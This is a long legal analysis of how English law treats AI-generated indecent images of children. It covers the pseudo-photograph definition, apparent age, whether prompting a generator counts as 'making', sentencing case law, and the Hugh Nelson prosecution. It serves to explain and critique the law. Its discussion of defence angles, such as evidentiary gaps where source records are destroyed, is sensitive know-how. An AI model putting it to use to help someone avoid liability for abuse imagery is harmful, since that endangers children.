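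The defendant's reading would also have odd results. If a photorealistic image of an imaginary child were not a pseudo-photograph of a child, the exclusion in the 2009 Act would not apply to it. The defendant could then be guilty of possessing a prohibited image, if it met the narrower test for that offence. But that offence covers only possession. Someone who made and distributed thousands of photorealistic synthetic images would not commit the 1978 Act offences of making and distributing, while someone who altered one photograph would. The police would also have to find out whether each picture was based on a real child, a difficulty Akdeniz thought the 1994 amendment had removed.

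*Goodland* is awkward for a defendant who relies on the Act's purpose. The prosecution could have argued that the collage misused a real girl's picture and was the sort of thing the Act was meant to prevent, but the judges applied the words of the definition and allowed the appeal. If the Act's purpose could not bring an item within the definition when it did not look like a photograph, it is hard to see why the lack of a real child should exclude an item that does look like one.

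The prosecution's reading is therefore much the better one, but it does not appear to have been tested on appeal. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance cites appellate cases on indecency, age, making and possession, but none on whether a pseudo-photograph has to show a real child. Such a ruling would be an obvious one to include. Until there is one, a defendant can still argue that the Act requires a real child.

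### Visible mistakes and "AI-generated" labels

Many AI-generated pictures contain mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers or a shop sign in an alphabet that does not exist. Does a picture with an obvious mistake still appear to be a photograph?

The answer depends on what "appears to be" means. It could mean that the picture would deceive a viewer into thinking somebody took it with a camera, in which case a visible error such as a sixth finger might be a defence. Or it could mean that the picture looks like a photograph, whether or not anybody would believe it was one. The photocopy remark in *Goodland* supports the second meaning, because it accepts that a picture might be a pseudo-photograph even though it plainly does not look genuine.

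The second meaning is also more workable. Under the first, the law would cover fewer images as the public became better at spotting AI-generated pictures, and the same file could be a pseudo-photograph to one jury and not to the next. An offender could also avoid liability by deliberately leaving in a mistake. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* reads the courts as having said that an image which is obviously not a photograph cannot be a pseudo-photograph. That is consistent with the second meaning if "obviously not a photograph" refers to pictures that look like drawings, renderings or pieces of taped paper. The article concludes that deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-generated or AI-altered images, "probably do meet the standard" where they depict a child.

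Some pictures must still be too crude to pass the test of appearance. The College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* reports that Hugh Nelson's images, made from photographs of real children, fell short of the standard because they looked like cartoons. A picture with one bad hand but convincing skin, light and background is much closer to a photograph. For pictures between these two, the jury has to consider the picture as a whole, and reasonable juries may differ.

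A label reading "AI-generated" raises the same issue. If the label is in the file name or on the web page around the picture, it is not part of the image and should make no difference. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to ask whether the image would look like a photograph "if printed", and a printed copy would not normally carry either label.

A label printed across the picture is a slightly harder case, because it is part of what the viewer sees. But a photograph with the photographer's name stamped across it still looks like a photograph. The label describes how the picture was made, and section 7(7) applies however it was made. A defendant might have more success if the label hid most of the picture, though the picture might then not be indecent.

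### Apparent age and described age

Sellers and makers of synthetic images can claim any age for a figure, since there is no birth record to disprove it. Section 7(8) refers to the impression "conveyed by a pseudo-photograph", which suggests that the impression must come from the picture itself rather than from anything written about it.

If the figure looks like a young child, a caption giving her age as 21 should not help the defendant, because the picture still conveys the impression of a child. A website's statement that all the figures on it are adults should not help either, for the same reason.

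A figure who looks 30 therefore does not become a child because somebody describes her as 14 or typed that age into the program. The wording is less clear if the evidence of age is inside the picture. A birthday cake with 13 candles, for example, might contribute to the impression the image conveys. A jury would have to decide whether the cake outweighed an adult face and build. Since the subsection allows for some adult characteristics, the defendant could not win simply by pointing to one.

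The advertising offence in section 1(1)(d) depends on what the advertisement conveys. A seller who describes the figures in the pictures as children might still commit it, even if every figure is plainly an adult.

The test is different for real photographs, because the person in them has an actual age. The table assumes that every picture is indecent and that those in the right-hand column look like photographs.

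| How the person looks | Real photograph | Wholly synthetic image |
|---|---|---|
| Like a child, although described as an adult | Not covered if the person was in fact 18 or over | Covered, because the impression is of a child |
| Like an adult, although described as a child | Covered if the person was in fact under 18 | Not covered, unless something else in the picture makes the predominant impression that of a child |
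| Somewhere around 18 | The jury decides the person's actual age, using the picture and any other evidence | The jury decides what impression the picture conveys |

A photograph of a young-looking woman of 19 can therefore be lawful while a synthetic image that looks just like it is not. The reason is that the woman is an adult who can decide for herself whether to pose, and the defendant may be able to prove her age. Neither point applies to the synthetic figure, because there is no real person whose age could be proved or whose choice could be respected.

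This difference depends on photographs and pseudo-photographs being separate categories, which is the better view. The Act refers to them throughout as alternatives, and the definition of a child as a person under 18 would have almost no effect if every photograph were subject to the rule about impressions. On a very literal reading of section 7(7), a real photograph might seem to be a pseudo-photograph as well, because it also "appears to be a photograph". The photograph of the 19-year-old would then be unlawful because of the impression it gives. A similar problem once arose with digital cameras. According to *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making*, a digital photograph was at one point thought to be technically a pseudo-photograph, but the courts have since treated it as a photograph.

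Mistakes are most likely with the last row of the table. Parliament wrote the rule about impressions when the age limit was still 16. Jurors must now apply the same words to a limit of 18, and many 17-year-olds look no different from 19-year-olds. The police may be able to trace the person in a real photograph and find out their age, but jurors can judge a synthetic figure only by the picture. Expert evidence on age is inadmissible under *R v Land*, so a jury that cannot tell whether the figure looks 17 or 19 should acquit.

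A file label that describes the content as adult could still help a defendant who is charged with simple possession and never opened the file. Under *Regina v Collier*, the lack-of-knowledge defence is available to someone who had not seen the image and had no reason to think it represented a child.

### How investigators apply the test

Prosecutors must choose between the 1978 Act and the 2009 Act before trial. The Crown Prosecution Service's "if printed" test is meant to guide that choice. If the image would look like a photograph when printed, they should charge it as a photograph or pseudo-photograph. The guidance says that some high-quality AI-generated images can pass as photographs and that "it is possible to prosecute" them as pseudo-photographs. The wording is cautious, but it makes no exception for images of children who do not exist.

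The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has applied the same test to a large sample of images from a dark web forum for AI-generated material, which it studied from 9 March to 7 April 2024. YJLC's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a briefing for lawyers who represent children, reports that the IWF found 90% of the images it reviewed realistic enough to be treated as pseudo-photographs under the 1978 Act.

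If that proportion is typical, the 1978 Act is the main law for AI-generated images and the 2009 Act covers the rest. But the figure comes from one forum, whose users may have valued realism more than other people do, and the IWF's analysts, not juries, judged the images. It also measures only realism, so it does not show how many images were wholly synthetic and how many copied a real child's likeness. However, image generators have improved since the spring of 2024, so the share of realistic images is more likely to have risen than fallen.

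The number of reports containing AI-generated abuse imagery that the IWF dealt with rose from 51 in 2023 to 245 in 2024, according to Holder's *AI Generated Indecent Images and Pseudo-Photographs of Children* (2026). In 2025 there were 498 reports, containing 8,111 images and videos, according to the IWF and National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse material generated by artificial intelligence* (2026).

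That last document is a guide for teachers and others who work with children. It says that CSAM is always illegal "regardless of how it is created", includes entirely AI-generated content in its list of methods, and tells readers that it is not their job to work out how an image was made. This is sensible advice for a teacher, who should report the image in any case. But the claim about illegality is a little too broad as a statement of law, because an image that does not look like a photograph has to meet the narrower test in the 2009 Act, which requires more than indecency. YJLC therefore advises defence lawyers to check that prosecutors have distinguished properly between pseudo-photographs and prohibited images.

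### Convictions for prompt-generated images

Courts have already sentenced people who used written prompts to create such images. Holder, a solicitor, describes the 2025 case of Thomas Rowley. Police found more than 1,900 images on his computer and phone, including hundreds in Category A, the most serious of the three sentencing categories. Rowley had generated some of the images with AI, using his own prompts. He received a 15-month prison sentence, suspended for two years. A police officer said that the use of AI "is treated just as severely as using actual photographs".

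Rowley's case shows that prompt-generated images can form part of a successful prosecution. However, the AI-generated images were only some of those found, so his sentence does not show what would have happened if they had been the only ones. His use of prompts also does not establish that the children were imaginary, since a prompt can produce the likeness of a real child.

The way prosecutors draft charges makes such mixed results likely. The Crown Prosecution Service recommends no more than three counts for each type of offence, one covering all the images in each category of seriousness. A single count may therefore include hundreds of photographs and a few synthetic images. If the defendant pleads guilty to it, or a jury convicts, nobody has to decide whether the synthetic images would have been enough for a conviction on their own. According to the guidance, defendants do not usually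 dispute that the images are indecent images of children. They are more likely to deny having made or possessed them.

A person who has only wholly synthetic images would be harder to deal with in this routine way. Police software compares the files on a seized device with a national database of known images. A newly generated picture will not be in that database, so an officer would have to view and describe it. The Crown Prosecution Service's streamlined procedure for low-risk suspects probably would not apply either, because it is limited to known images and excludes the making of new ones.

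The guidance allows a separate count where a defendant disputes having made some of the images. A prosecutor could do the same when a defendant admits the photographs but argues that the synthetic images show no child. The judge would then have to rule on the meaning of section 7(8), and a conviction on that count would give the Court of Appeal a chance to settle it.

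## From downloading to prompting: Bowden, Jayson and Jaycock

A person who types a request into an image generator does not photograph, draw or edit anything, so a court can convict them of making an indecent pseudo-photograph only if it treats sending the request as making the resulting picture. No appeal court appears to have ruled on this, but the courts have interpreted "make" so widely since 1999 that a court should have little difficulty doing so. There is more room for argument about what the person knew when they sent the request, whether the program's operator also made the picture, and how severe the sentence should be.

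### Downloading and printing

The leading case on the word "make" is *R v Jonathan Bowden* (1999), a Court of Appeal decision. Bowden, a schoolteacher, took his hard drive to a computer firm for repair, and the repairer found indecent images of boys on it. He had downloaded them from the internet for his own use, printing some and storing others on disc. The prosecution accepted that he had not distributed any of them and that each already existed elsewhere in visually identical form.

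Bowden admitted possessing the images but argued that he had not made them. His counsel said Parliament had added "make" in 1994 for pseudo-photographs only, so a person could take a photograph or make a pseudo-photograph, but could not make a photograph. Alternatively, counsel argued that "make" meant "create", and that downloading or printing a picture does not create it.

The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. It gave "make" its dictionary meaning, which includes "to cause to exist". Since the Act treats a copy of a photograph as a photograph, a person who causes a copy to exist has made a photograph. The court also agreed with the prosecution that the Act was concerned with the spread of images as well as their creation, and that someone who downloads a picture from abroad may be bringing new material into the country.

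In *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making*, the legal academic Alisdair Gillespie finds that last point weak, because a court could hardly ever know whether a copy was already in the country. He accepts that the decision was technically correct, but suspects the real reason was sentencing. The maximum sentence for making was then six times the maximum for possession. Gillespie thinks the courts would probably have treated Bowden as a possessor if he had downloaded the images after Parliament raised both maximums in 2000. But the result of the appeal fits this theory rather badly, since the judges replaced Bowden's prison sentences with a conditional discharge.

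The dispute matters less for people who generate images than for people who download them. Bowden's own counsel accepted that section 1 covered the creation of pseudo-photographs by people who had no contact with the subjects. If the Supreme Court overruled *Bowden*, somebody who downloaded a synthetic image could deny having made it, but the person who generated it would still have made it, because they would have created a picture that did not exist before in any form.

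### Copies the defendant did not know about

Four months after *Bowden*, the High Court had to decide whether a person makes copies if he does not know they exist. The defendant, Atkins, had viewed indecent photographs online and deliberately saved some in a directory. His browser had automatically saved others in its cache, which temporarily holds recently viewed pages. The court heard his case together with Goodland's appeal over the taped photographs.

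The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Graham Westgarth Smith, Mike Jayson* (2002) sets out the facts of Atkins's case. The magistrate was not sure that Atkins knew about the cache, but convicted him of possessing the images in it. The magistrate dismissed the charges of making because he thought that storing or copying a file was not an act of creation. The High Court disagreed on both points. It held that Atkins had made the photographs he saved in the directory, but had neither made nor possessed the cached ones, because he did not know the cache existed.

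Lord Justice Simon Brown was bound to follow *Bowden*, and apparently did so reluctantly. The digest *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions; Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions* quotes him as finding it "problematic enough" that an offence with no defence covered intentional copying. Including unintentional copying would "go altogether too far". It would also mean that the same facts proved both possession and the more serious offence of making.

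### Attachments and web pages

*Smith and Jayson* concerned two men who had looked at images without choosing to save them. A stranger had sent Smith indecent images as email attachments to thank him for a picture he had posted to an online newsgroup. Smith replied that he had not seen them before, and later asked for more. His counsel argued that he had simply opened an unsolicited email, and that if this counted as making an image, innocent people would be guilty too.

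The Court of Appeal agreed that a person who opens an attachment without suspecting what it contains commits no offence. Smith could not rely on this, because a jury could find from the emails that he knew what the attachments were likely to show.

Jayson had viewed images on web pages, and his browser had cached them. He had thirty years' experience with computers, and his counsel conceded that he knew how the cache worked. He argued that making an image requires an intention to store it and retrieve it later. The court held that calling up an image causes it to exist on the screen, even if only for a second. Making had to be a "deliberate and intentional act", and the defendant had to know that the result would be an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, or that this was likely. The defendant did not need to intend to keep it. LCCSA's *R v (1) Graham Westgarth Smith (2) Mike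 Jayson* (2002) records that leave to appeal to the House of Lords was refused.

Gillespie doubts that displaying an image on a screen is enough by itself to count as making it, since nobody would say that a person watching television has made the programme. He argues that the court's remark about screens cannot be binding, because browsers at the time would have saved a file anyway. The judgment is difficult to read that way, because the prosecution had relied on the screen and the cache as separate grounds, and the court upheld the first before it turned to the second.

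The Crown Prosecution Service follows the court's view. It tells prosecutors that a person who watches a live stream of abuse has made the images by causing them to appear on a device, even if the stream leaves no trace on it. By the same reasoning, a person who generates a picture with an online service and looks at it has made it, even if they don't save a copy.

### When somebody types a request

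Sending the request is a deliberate act that causes a new picture to exist. A defendant could not easily distinguish Bowden or Jayson by saying that the program did the work, since the same was true of Bowden's printer and Jayson's browser. It should not matter if the program runs on a computer abroad, since the image still appears on the user's screen in England or Wales, and Bowden's pictures may also have come from abroad.

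YJLC warns that children who use AI tools may face charges for conduct that Parliament did not originally contemplate. Parliament did not foresee the technology, but creating a picture by computer is closer to what it had in mind in 1994 than opening an email is.

The user's knowledge is harder to prove. The trial judge in Jayson's case described how a person browsing the web might start with a general search and end by clicking on a small preview, knowing exactly which picture will fill the screen. An image generator gives no preview of the picture it will make, and the same prompt can produce different pictures. The prosecution therefore has to prove what the user expected when they sent the prompt.

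If the user asked for an indecent, realistic picture of a child and got one, the request is good evidence of that knowledge. The user did not know exactly how the picture would look, but only had to know what it was likely to be. If the program blocks the request, nobody has made an image, so a prosecutor would have to consider a charge of attempt.

The user may instead have foreseen the result without asking for it. For example, somebody may request indecent pictures of adults from a program that they know from experience often produces figures who look like children. The closest authority is *R v Harrison* (2007). According to *Pop–ups and Child Pornography* (2007), a note from the Society for Computers and Law, Harrison visited lawful pornographic websites on which illegal images appeared automatically in pop-up windows. He was guilty if he knew that the pop-ups on certain sites were likely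 to be illegal images, which the jury could infer from his previous use of those sites.

A record of earlier results could be used in the same way in a case about AI. A user who had seen the program produce illegal images several times, and kept sending similar requests, would have trouble claiming not to know that more were likely. The prosecution would have to show more than a general awareness that AI programs make mistakes. Harrison had complained that the trial judge confused the likelihood of a pop-up with the likelihood that it would be illegal, and the court accepted that the jury had to be sure he knew about both.

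Neither case settles what probability counts as "likely", or whether it applies to one picture or to a whole session. If 1% of a program's pictures are illegal, any single picture is unlikely to be illegal, but someone who asks for a hundred has about a 63% chance of getting at least one that is. The test in *Smith and Jayson* refers to "the image made", which suggests that the jury should consider each picture separately. *Harrison* gives some support to considering the whole session, because the jury there looked at what was likely to happen when the defendant visited a site.

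The cases also leave some doubt about what a defendant must know about the person's age. *R v Land* held that a jury did not need to find that the defendant knew the person's age, whereas *Smith and Jayson* required knowledge that the image was likely to be "of a child". The difference could decide a case in which a user asks for a figure aged 19 and gets one who looks 16. *Smith and Jayson* is probably the better guide because it is the later decision and deals directly with making.

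A user who is completely surprised by the result has not committed the offence, just like somebody who opens an attachment without suspecting anything. The Crown Prosecution Service says that receiving an unsolicited image on social media can count as making, but receipt without knowledge cannot be enough.

What the user does next may still be an offence. Saving a new copy of the picture after seeing it is intentional copying, which *Atkins* treats as making. Sending the same request again is risky too, because the result would no longer be a surprise. A user who leaves the picture where the program stored it, knowing it is there, may be in possession of it.

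### Whether the operator makes the image too

Harrison's counsel argued that the website designers, not Harrison, had made the pop-up images. The Court of Appeal thought this was contrary to authority and to the ordinary meaning of the words. A court would presumably also reject an argument by a user of an online image generator that the company running it, not the user, had made the images.

The company may also have made the image. Moore (2016), in *Indecent Images*, summarises *Harrison* as holding that the user, not the designer, was the maker, but the paragraph that SCL reproduces is narrower. In it, the court rejected the idea that the designer made the images instead of the user, and it did not need to decide whether the designer had made them as well. Under the dictionary meaning in *Bowden*, two people could both cause the same picture to exist.

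The operator's better defence is lack of knowledge. Its system answers requests automatically, usually before any employee reads them. The operator may know that a few of its millions of users will obtain illegal images, but that is different from knowing that a particular picture is likely to be illegal. If general knowledge were enough, almost any company whose safeguards sometimes failed would be making indecent images of children, and a court would probably hesitate to hold that. This is also a reason to consider each picture separately when the defendant is a user.

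An operator that knew a certain kind of request regularly produced illegal images, and did nothing about it, would be closer to Harrison's position. But Harrison chose to visit each site, and no court has decided whether leaving a service running is a sufficiently deliberate act. In their memorandum, the Crown Prosecution Service and the police accept that people who run networks and online services professionally may be at risk of prosecution, but the memorandum is meant to reassure those who are acting against abuse images. Parliament has since created a separate offence that covers supplying some generators.

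If the program runs entirely on the user's own computer, there is no operator to share responsibility at the time. The developer may have released the program months earlier and know nothing about the request.

### Why the choice of charge matters

Legitimate reason is a defence to possession but not to making. Smith's counsel argued that "make" should therefore be read narrowly, because Parliament could not have intended a wide offence with no such defence. The Court of Appeal saw "nothing surprising or absurd" in limiting the defences to other offences.

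Gillespie shows the effect with an example. Karl downloads an indecent photograph from a website, while Lee asks somebody to send him the same photograph by post. Both end up with a copy and are equally distant from the original abuse. Yet Karl has made an indecent photograph and Lee has only possessed one, so Lee could raise defences that Karl could not. Gillespie says a person in Karl's position depends wholly on the prosecutor's discretion.

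Gillespie's objection applies fully to people who receive synthetic images. A researcher who is sent one on a disc and keeps it there may have a legitimate reason for possessing it. If the same image arrives as an email attachment and she opens it knowing what it is, she has made it and must rely on section 1B, the crime-investigation exception, which may not cover her. The objection is weaker for someone who generates the image, because they create a new picture rather than receive an existing one, but they may still have a good reason that the Act does not recognise.

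Prosecutors have reason to prefer the charge of making. To be guilty of possession, the defendant must have custody or control of the image and be able to access it, which can be hard to prove if they have deleted it. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that making can still be charged if the evidence shows that the image was once downloaded or otherwise transferred onto the device. A user who generates a picture and later deletes it may therefore be guilty of making it, even if they can no longer retrieve it. In 2016 Moore, a defence barrister, described an increasing use of making charges and called the law "Draconian".

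### Gillespie's proposal: accessing, distributing and producing

Gillespie argues that liability now depends on how a computer created a file, when it should depend on what the offender did. His main example is *R v Hargrave* (2025), in which a police officer filmed his teenage stepdaughter with a hidden camera. Prosecutors charged the filming as voyeurism and the storage of the resulting files as making indecent photographs. They did not charge him with taking indecent photographs. The courts then treated voyeurism, which has a maximum sentence of two years, as the main offence. Gillespie believes that prosecutors had become so used to charging "making" for stored files that they missed the obvious offence of "taking".

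He proposes replacing the current offences with three:

- accessing, which would cover possession, copying, downloading and intentional viewing, including of live streams
- distribution, which would include knowingly making images available as well as sending them
- production, which would mean creating an original image, including a pseudo-photograph.

Under this scheme, Bowden, Smith and Jayson would all have accessed images rather than produced them. The only pseudo-photograph Gillespie describes under production is an altered picture, but a person who generates a wholly synthetic image also creates an original one. Anyone who later downloads that image would be accessing it. The scheme would therefore distinguish generating an image from downloading it, which the 1978 Act now treats alike.

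It would still leave open whether a user had "produced" an image they foresaw but did not want, and whether the operator had produced it too. Much would also depend on which defences Parliament attached to accessing. If it attached none, Lee would lose the defences he has now and Karl would gain nothing.

### Possession or production at sentence

Judges already use a version of Gillespie's distinction when they pass sentence. The sentencing guideline, in effect since April 2014, divides offenders' conduct into possession, distribution and production. Under it, judges treat simple downloading as possession even if the conviction is for making.

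The table gives the starting points for Category A, the most serious category of image, and Category C, the least serious, with the normal range in brackets. The figures for Category A come from Crimeline's *Robin Warnes [2019] EWCA Crim 1563* and the Court of Appeal's *R v Bateman* (2020), and those for Category C from the Court of Appeal's *R v Alexander Johnston* (2026).

| Category | Possession | Production |
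|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year (6 months to 3 years) | 6 years (4 to 9 years) |
| C | High-level community order (medium-level community order to 26 weeks) | 18 months (1 to 3 years) |

The ranges for Category A do not overlap. Between 2020 and 2024 the Court of Appeal had two conflicting decisions on which range applied to a person who combined lawful pictures into an indecent pseudo-photograph.

In *R v Norval* (2015), the offender had done this with pictures from other sources. According to 5SAH, a set of barristers' chambers, the Court of Appeal accepted that he had technically produced the images but said judges should treat such cases as possession.

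Five years later, nobody cited *Norval* to the court in *Bateman*. Bateman had put the face of a 12-year-old girl he knew onto somebody else's lawful picture of adults. The guideline defined production as including the making of an image "at source". His counsel argued that Bateman had not made the original picture, that it was legal, and that the result recorded no actual abuse.

The Court of Appeal replied that "includes" allowed for other kinds of production. An image might begin as a download and become something different and more offensive, so there could be hybrids of possession and production. Bateman's changes had turned a lawful image into an unlawful one, and the judge was entitled to call that production. The court upheld a total sentence of four years for these and his other offences, which included voyeurism.

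The conflict came before the Court of Appeal in *R v Jaycock* (2024). Jaycock had used software to put children's faces onto pictures of adults. The Public Defender Service's *Sentencing* reports eleven images, eight of them in Category A, and a sentence of three years and ten months. The court could choose between its two inconsistent earlier decisions, and it preferred *Bateman*. Conduct that amounts to creating a new indecent image should generally count as production.

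The court kept one part of *Norval*. 5SAH, the chambers whose barrister represented Jaycock, reports that judges should still consider a lower sentence within the production range, because making a pseudo-photograph is less harmful and less blameworthy than photographing the abuse of a child. The chambers also criticises the idea of a hybrid, because the source pictures in these cases were lawful and so nobody had "possessed" them in the guideline's sense before altering them. On this view, *Jaycock* simply changed the usual category from possession to production.

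### The sentence for a wholly synthetic image

On the reasoning in *Jaycock*, generating a wholly synthetic image is production. It is a clearer case than Jaycock's own because it involves no downloaded picture that could make it a hybrid. Even *Norval* might not have helped the defendant, since it concerned images made from other images.

The defendant has a much better argument about sentence length. Counsel in *Bateman* relied on an earlier principle that an offence is more serious the closer the offender was to the original abuse and the more responsible they were for it. A wholly synthetic image involves no original abuse. Bateman and Jaycock also used the faces of real children, which wronged those children even if nobody touched them. If those offenders could ask for a reduction, somebody who depicted no real child should be able to ask for a larger one.

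But *Jaycock* allows for the reduction within the production range. For a Category A image, the bottom of that range is four years, a year more than the top of the range for possession. A judge can go lower for a guilty plea or personal mitigation, but a one-third reduction for an early plea would still leave two years and eight months. Thomas Rowley, who had used his own prompts to generate some of his images, received a suspended sentence of 15 months. That sentence is easier to understand if the images he generated were in a lower category, or if the judge did not treat them as production.

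A person who generates a Category A image and a person who downloads it can both be convicted of making it, but the sentencing starting point is six times as long for the person who generated it. The police may find the file without any record of the request that produced it. To obtain the longer starting point, the prosecution would then have to prove that the defendant generated the image, even though the conviction did not require that proof.

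The charge can also limit the sentence. Johnston, a former teacher, pleaded guilty to possessing photographs of a pupil that he had taken in the 1970s, before the 1978 Act came into force. The trial judge sentenced him as a producer. The Court of Appeal reduced the sentence from 51 weeks to nine months, because a court cannot sentence a person for an offence of which they have not been convicted, or for something that was not a crime when they did it. Generating an indecent pseudo-photograph is now a crime, so a user of an AI program could rely only on the first reason. It would be a strong argument against using the starting point for production if prosecutors charged the user with possession alone.

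## Images taken from real children: the prosecution of Hugh Nelson

Bateman and Jaycock put real children's faces into images that the courts treated as pseudo-photographs. Hugh Nelson also worked from photographs of real children, but according to the police his images looked like cartoons. Prosecutors therefore relied on a different part of the 1978 Act, section 7(4A), which covers derived images.

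### The commissions and the charges

Nelson took orders in encrypted internet chatrooms. Customers sent him ordinary photographs of a child, such as school or holiday pictures. He used 3D modelling software with an AI face-transfer function to create a figure that looked like the child, then made abuse images of that figure. Greater Manchester Police say in their article for the College of Policing that most of his customers were the children's fathers, uncles, family friends or neighbours.

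In May 2023 Nelson described the business to an undercover officer. He had more than 60 characters and charged £80 to create a new one, according to *"Landmark" prosecution for David Toal* (2024), published by Exchange Chambers, the prosecuting barrister's chambers. He admitted making about £5,000 in 18 months. Only some of the images he made to order used real children.

Police arrested him in June 2023. He pleaded guilty to five charges the following month, and to another 11 after officers examined his devices further. The table shows the charges as they appear in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*.

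| Offence | Counts admitted on 3 July 2023 | Counts admitted on 9 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributing indecent photographs of children | 4 | 3 |
| Making indecent photographs of children | 0 | 3 |
| Possessing prohibited images of children | 0 | 1 |
| Publishing an obscene article | 1 | 0 |
| Encouraging or assisting the rape of a child under 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Attempting to cause a child under 16 to engage in sexual activity | 0 | 1 |

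### The length of the sentence

Bolton Crown Court sentenced Nelson on 28 October 2024, but reports differ on the length of the sentence. The BBC's *Man who made 'depraved' child images with AI jailed* reports 18 years, "including six years on licence", which would mean 12 years in custody. The police article says he was jailed for over 20 years.

The Crown Prosecution Service, which brought the case, is the better source for the sentence, which it gives as 18 years' imprisonment with an additional six years on extended licence. This is an extended sentence, in which a long period of supervision follows the custodial term. Courts usually state the total of the two. In a separate case published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal described a custodial term of 20 years and an extended licence of five as an extended sentence of 25 years. On the same basis, Nelson's sentence was 24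 years, which may explain the police figure.

heise online's *England*, a German news report, adds that he cannot apply for parole for at least 12 years. That also fits the prosecution's account, because 12 years is two-thirds of 18, the point at which a prisoner serving an extended sentence can normally seek release.

Nelson's 18-year sentence is a poor guide to what a court would impose for AI-generated images alone. He had also encouraged three people to rape young children, and the Crown Prosecution Service does not say how much of the sentence related to the images.

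### Why appearance was a problem

The police accepted that Nelson's images failed the *Goodland* test of appearance and would typically have counted as prohibited images, for which the maximum sentence for possession is three years. But they thought charging him only with prohibited images would have been "a disservice to the victims", because the content was extreme and based on a photograph of a real child.

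The 2009 Act also has no offence of making or distributing prohibited images. *Possession of prohibited images of children* (Antoniou, 2013) explains that prosecutors who want to charge someone with distributing them have to consider the Obscene Publications Act 1959 instead. Without section 7(4A), prosecutors could not have charged Nelson with making the images, although making them to order was the core of his business.

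The records are not entirely consistent about how the images looked. A specialist prosecutor called them "realistic" when Nelson pleaded guilty in August 2024 (Crown Prosecution Service, *Man who created computer-generated child sex abuse images convicted*). A law firm's article, *Man sentenced for artificial intelligence enabled indecent image offences* (Peters, 2024), says the four distribution charges Nelson admitted in July 2023 were for pseudo-photographs. ABC News' *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI* also mentions guilty pleas to distributing pseudo-photographs.

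Some of the images may have been more realistic than others. The prosecution may also have chosen the label in the first weeks of the case, before it had worked out how to classify the images. Either way, the reasoning about derived images probably matters most for the charges that followed the full examination of his devices.

### What section 7(4A) covers

Section 7(4A) of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* extends the meaning of "photograph" to a tracing or other image, made by any means, that meets two conditions:

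- it is not itself a photograph or pseudo-photograph
- it is "derived from the whole or part of a photograph or pseudo-photograph", or from a combination of them.

A derived image therefore counts as a photograph under the Act even if it does not look like one, so prosecutors could charge Nelson with making indecent "photographs" that looked like cartoons. The rule about impressions also applies, so the figure in a derived image need only look like a child.

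Parliament added the provision in 2008 to deal with people who disguised photographs. Pinsent Masons' *Government proposes expanded child porn definitions* reports that the Home Office said in 2007 that police and children's organisations were increasingly finding images altered so that they no longer looked enough like photographs to be pseudo-photographs. Antoniou cites an example from prosecution guidance of the time, in which an offender traces a photograph, colours in the tracing and destroys the original. The tracing might record real abuse as clearly as the photograph did.

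The explanatory notes to the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* give similar examples, such as a pencil tracing or a computer tracing of a picture taken on a mobile phone. They also say the amendment covers derivatives of "indecent photographs or pseudo-photographs". Nelson's sources were school and holiday pictures, which were not indecent, so he might have been able to argue that section 7(4A) did not apply.

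The argument would probably have failed. The notes are not part of the Act, and the subsection refers to "a photograph" without requiring it to be indecent. Section 7(3) sets the test of indecency and applies it to the finished image. Antoniou describes a comparable case, *R v Murray* (2004), in which a man had edited a recording of a lawful medical documentary. The prosecution accepted that the documentary was not indecent, but the Court of Appeal held that his changes had made an indecent photograph and that the jury could judge the result independently of its source.

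The legal academic Suzanne Ost had already read section 7(4A) this way in *Criminalising Fabricated Images of Child Pornography* (2010). She gave the example of an image that used a child's head from an innocuous photograph, and thought the 1978 Act would cover it if it either looked like a photograph or was derived from one.

Ost and Antoniou also point out that a freehand drawing of the real abuse of a real child is not a derived image if the artist did not work from a photograph. A cartoon made by converting a photorealistic synthetic picture is a derived image even if no real child appears in either version, because the source can be a pseudo-photograph. Section 7(4A) happened to suit the case of Nelson's victims, but it requires a source picture, whether or not the child in it is real.

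### How the police sorted the images

Greater Manchester Police and the Crown Prosecution Service agreed criteria for classifying what was on Nelson's devices:

1. If the police could trace the finished image back to a real source image, they treated it as an indecent photograph.
2. If they did not have the source image, but a digital record or a chat showed that there had been one, they also treated the finished image as an indecent photograph.
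3. If there was no such evidence, they looked at the image itself. An image that looked like a photograph was an indecent image, and one that looked purely computer-generated was a prohibited image.

The software's developers showed investigators how to tell whether Nelson had used the face-transfer function, so the police could identify some images as coming from photographs of real children without finding the originals. The chat records, which were more important evidence, showed what a customer had sent and asked for, and the police also used them to find and protect the children.

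The police classified 1,807 images as indecent photographs that Nelson had made and 119 as indecent photographs that he had distributed across eight chats. Another 1,391 remained prohibited images because the police could not trace a source photograph. The article does not say whether the 119 were among the 1,807, but either way a little over 40% of the classified images were prohibited images.

Nelson may have based some of those 1,391 images on photographs of real children that he or a customer had since deleted. Two equally unrealistic images made from photographs of real children can therefore fall under different Acts because the police recovered the chat about only one of them. An offender who destroys his records may reduce his maximum sentence from ten years to three.

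A contested trial could raise a further difficulty. The chapter of the 2009 Act on *Images of children* excludes indecent photographs, including derived images, from the prohibited-image offence. Antoniou suggests that a defendant charged with possessing a prohibited image might argue that it was a pseudo-photograph, and that the prosecution would then have to disprove this. A defendant could also argue that it was a derived image. If the jurors thought there had probably been a source photograph but were not sure, they might be unable to convict him under either Act. This problem did not arise in Nelson's case because he pleaded guilty.

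The police are also helping to test tools for detecting AI-generated images, with mixed results so far. Even a reliable tool would not be enough to classify an image like Nelson's, because it would show that AI had been used but not whether the image was made from a photograph.

### Is the case a precedent?

The police article calls the case a "landmark ruling" and says that its treatment of cartoon-style images "is now stated case law". The German report also says the court confirmed that the images are classified as photographs.

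Nelson's case set no binding precedent, because a Crown Court's decision does not bind any other court. He pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether his images were derived from photographs. The judge's acceptance of his plea to making indecent photographs did not settle how far the definition of a photograph extends. No published account describes a contested legal argument or a reasoned ruling on section 7(4A). The sorting criteria came from discussions between the police and prosecutors.

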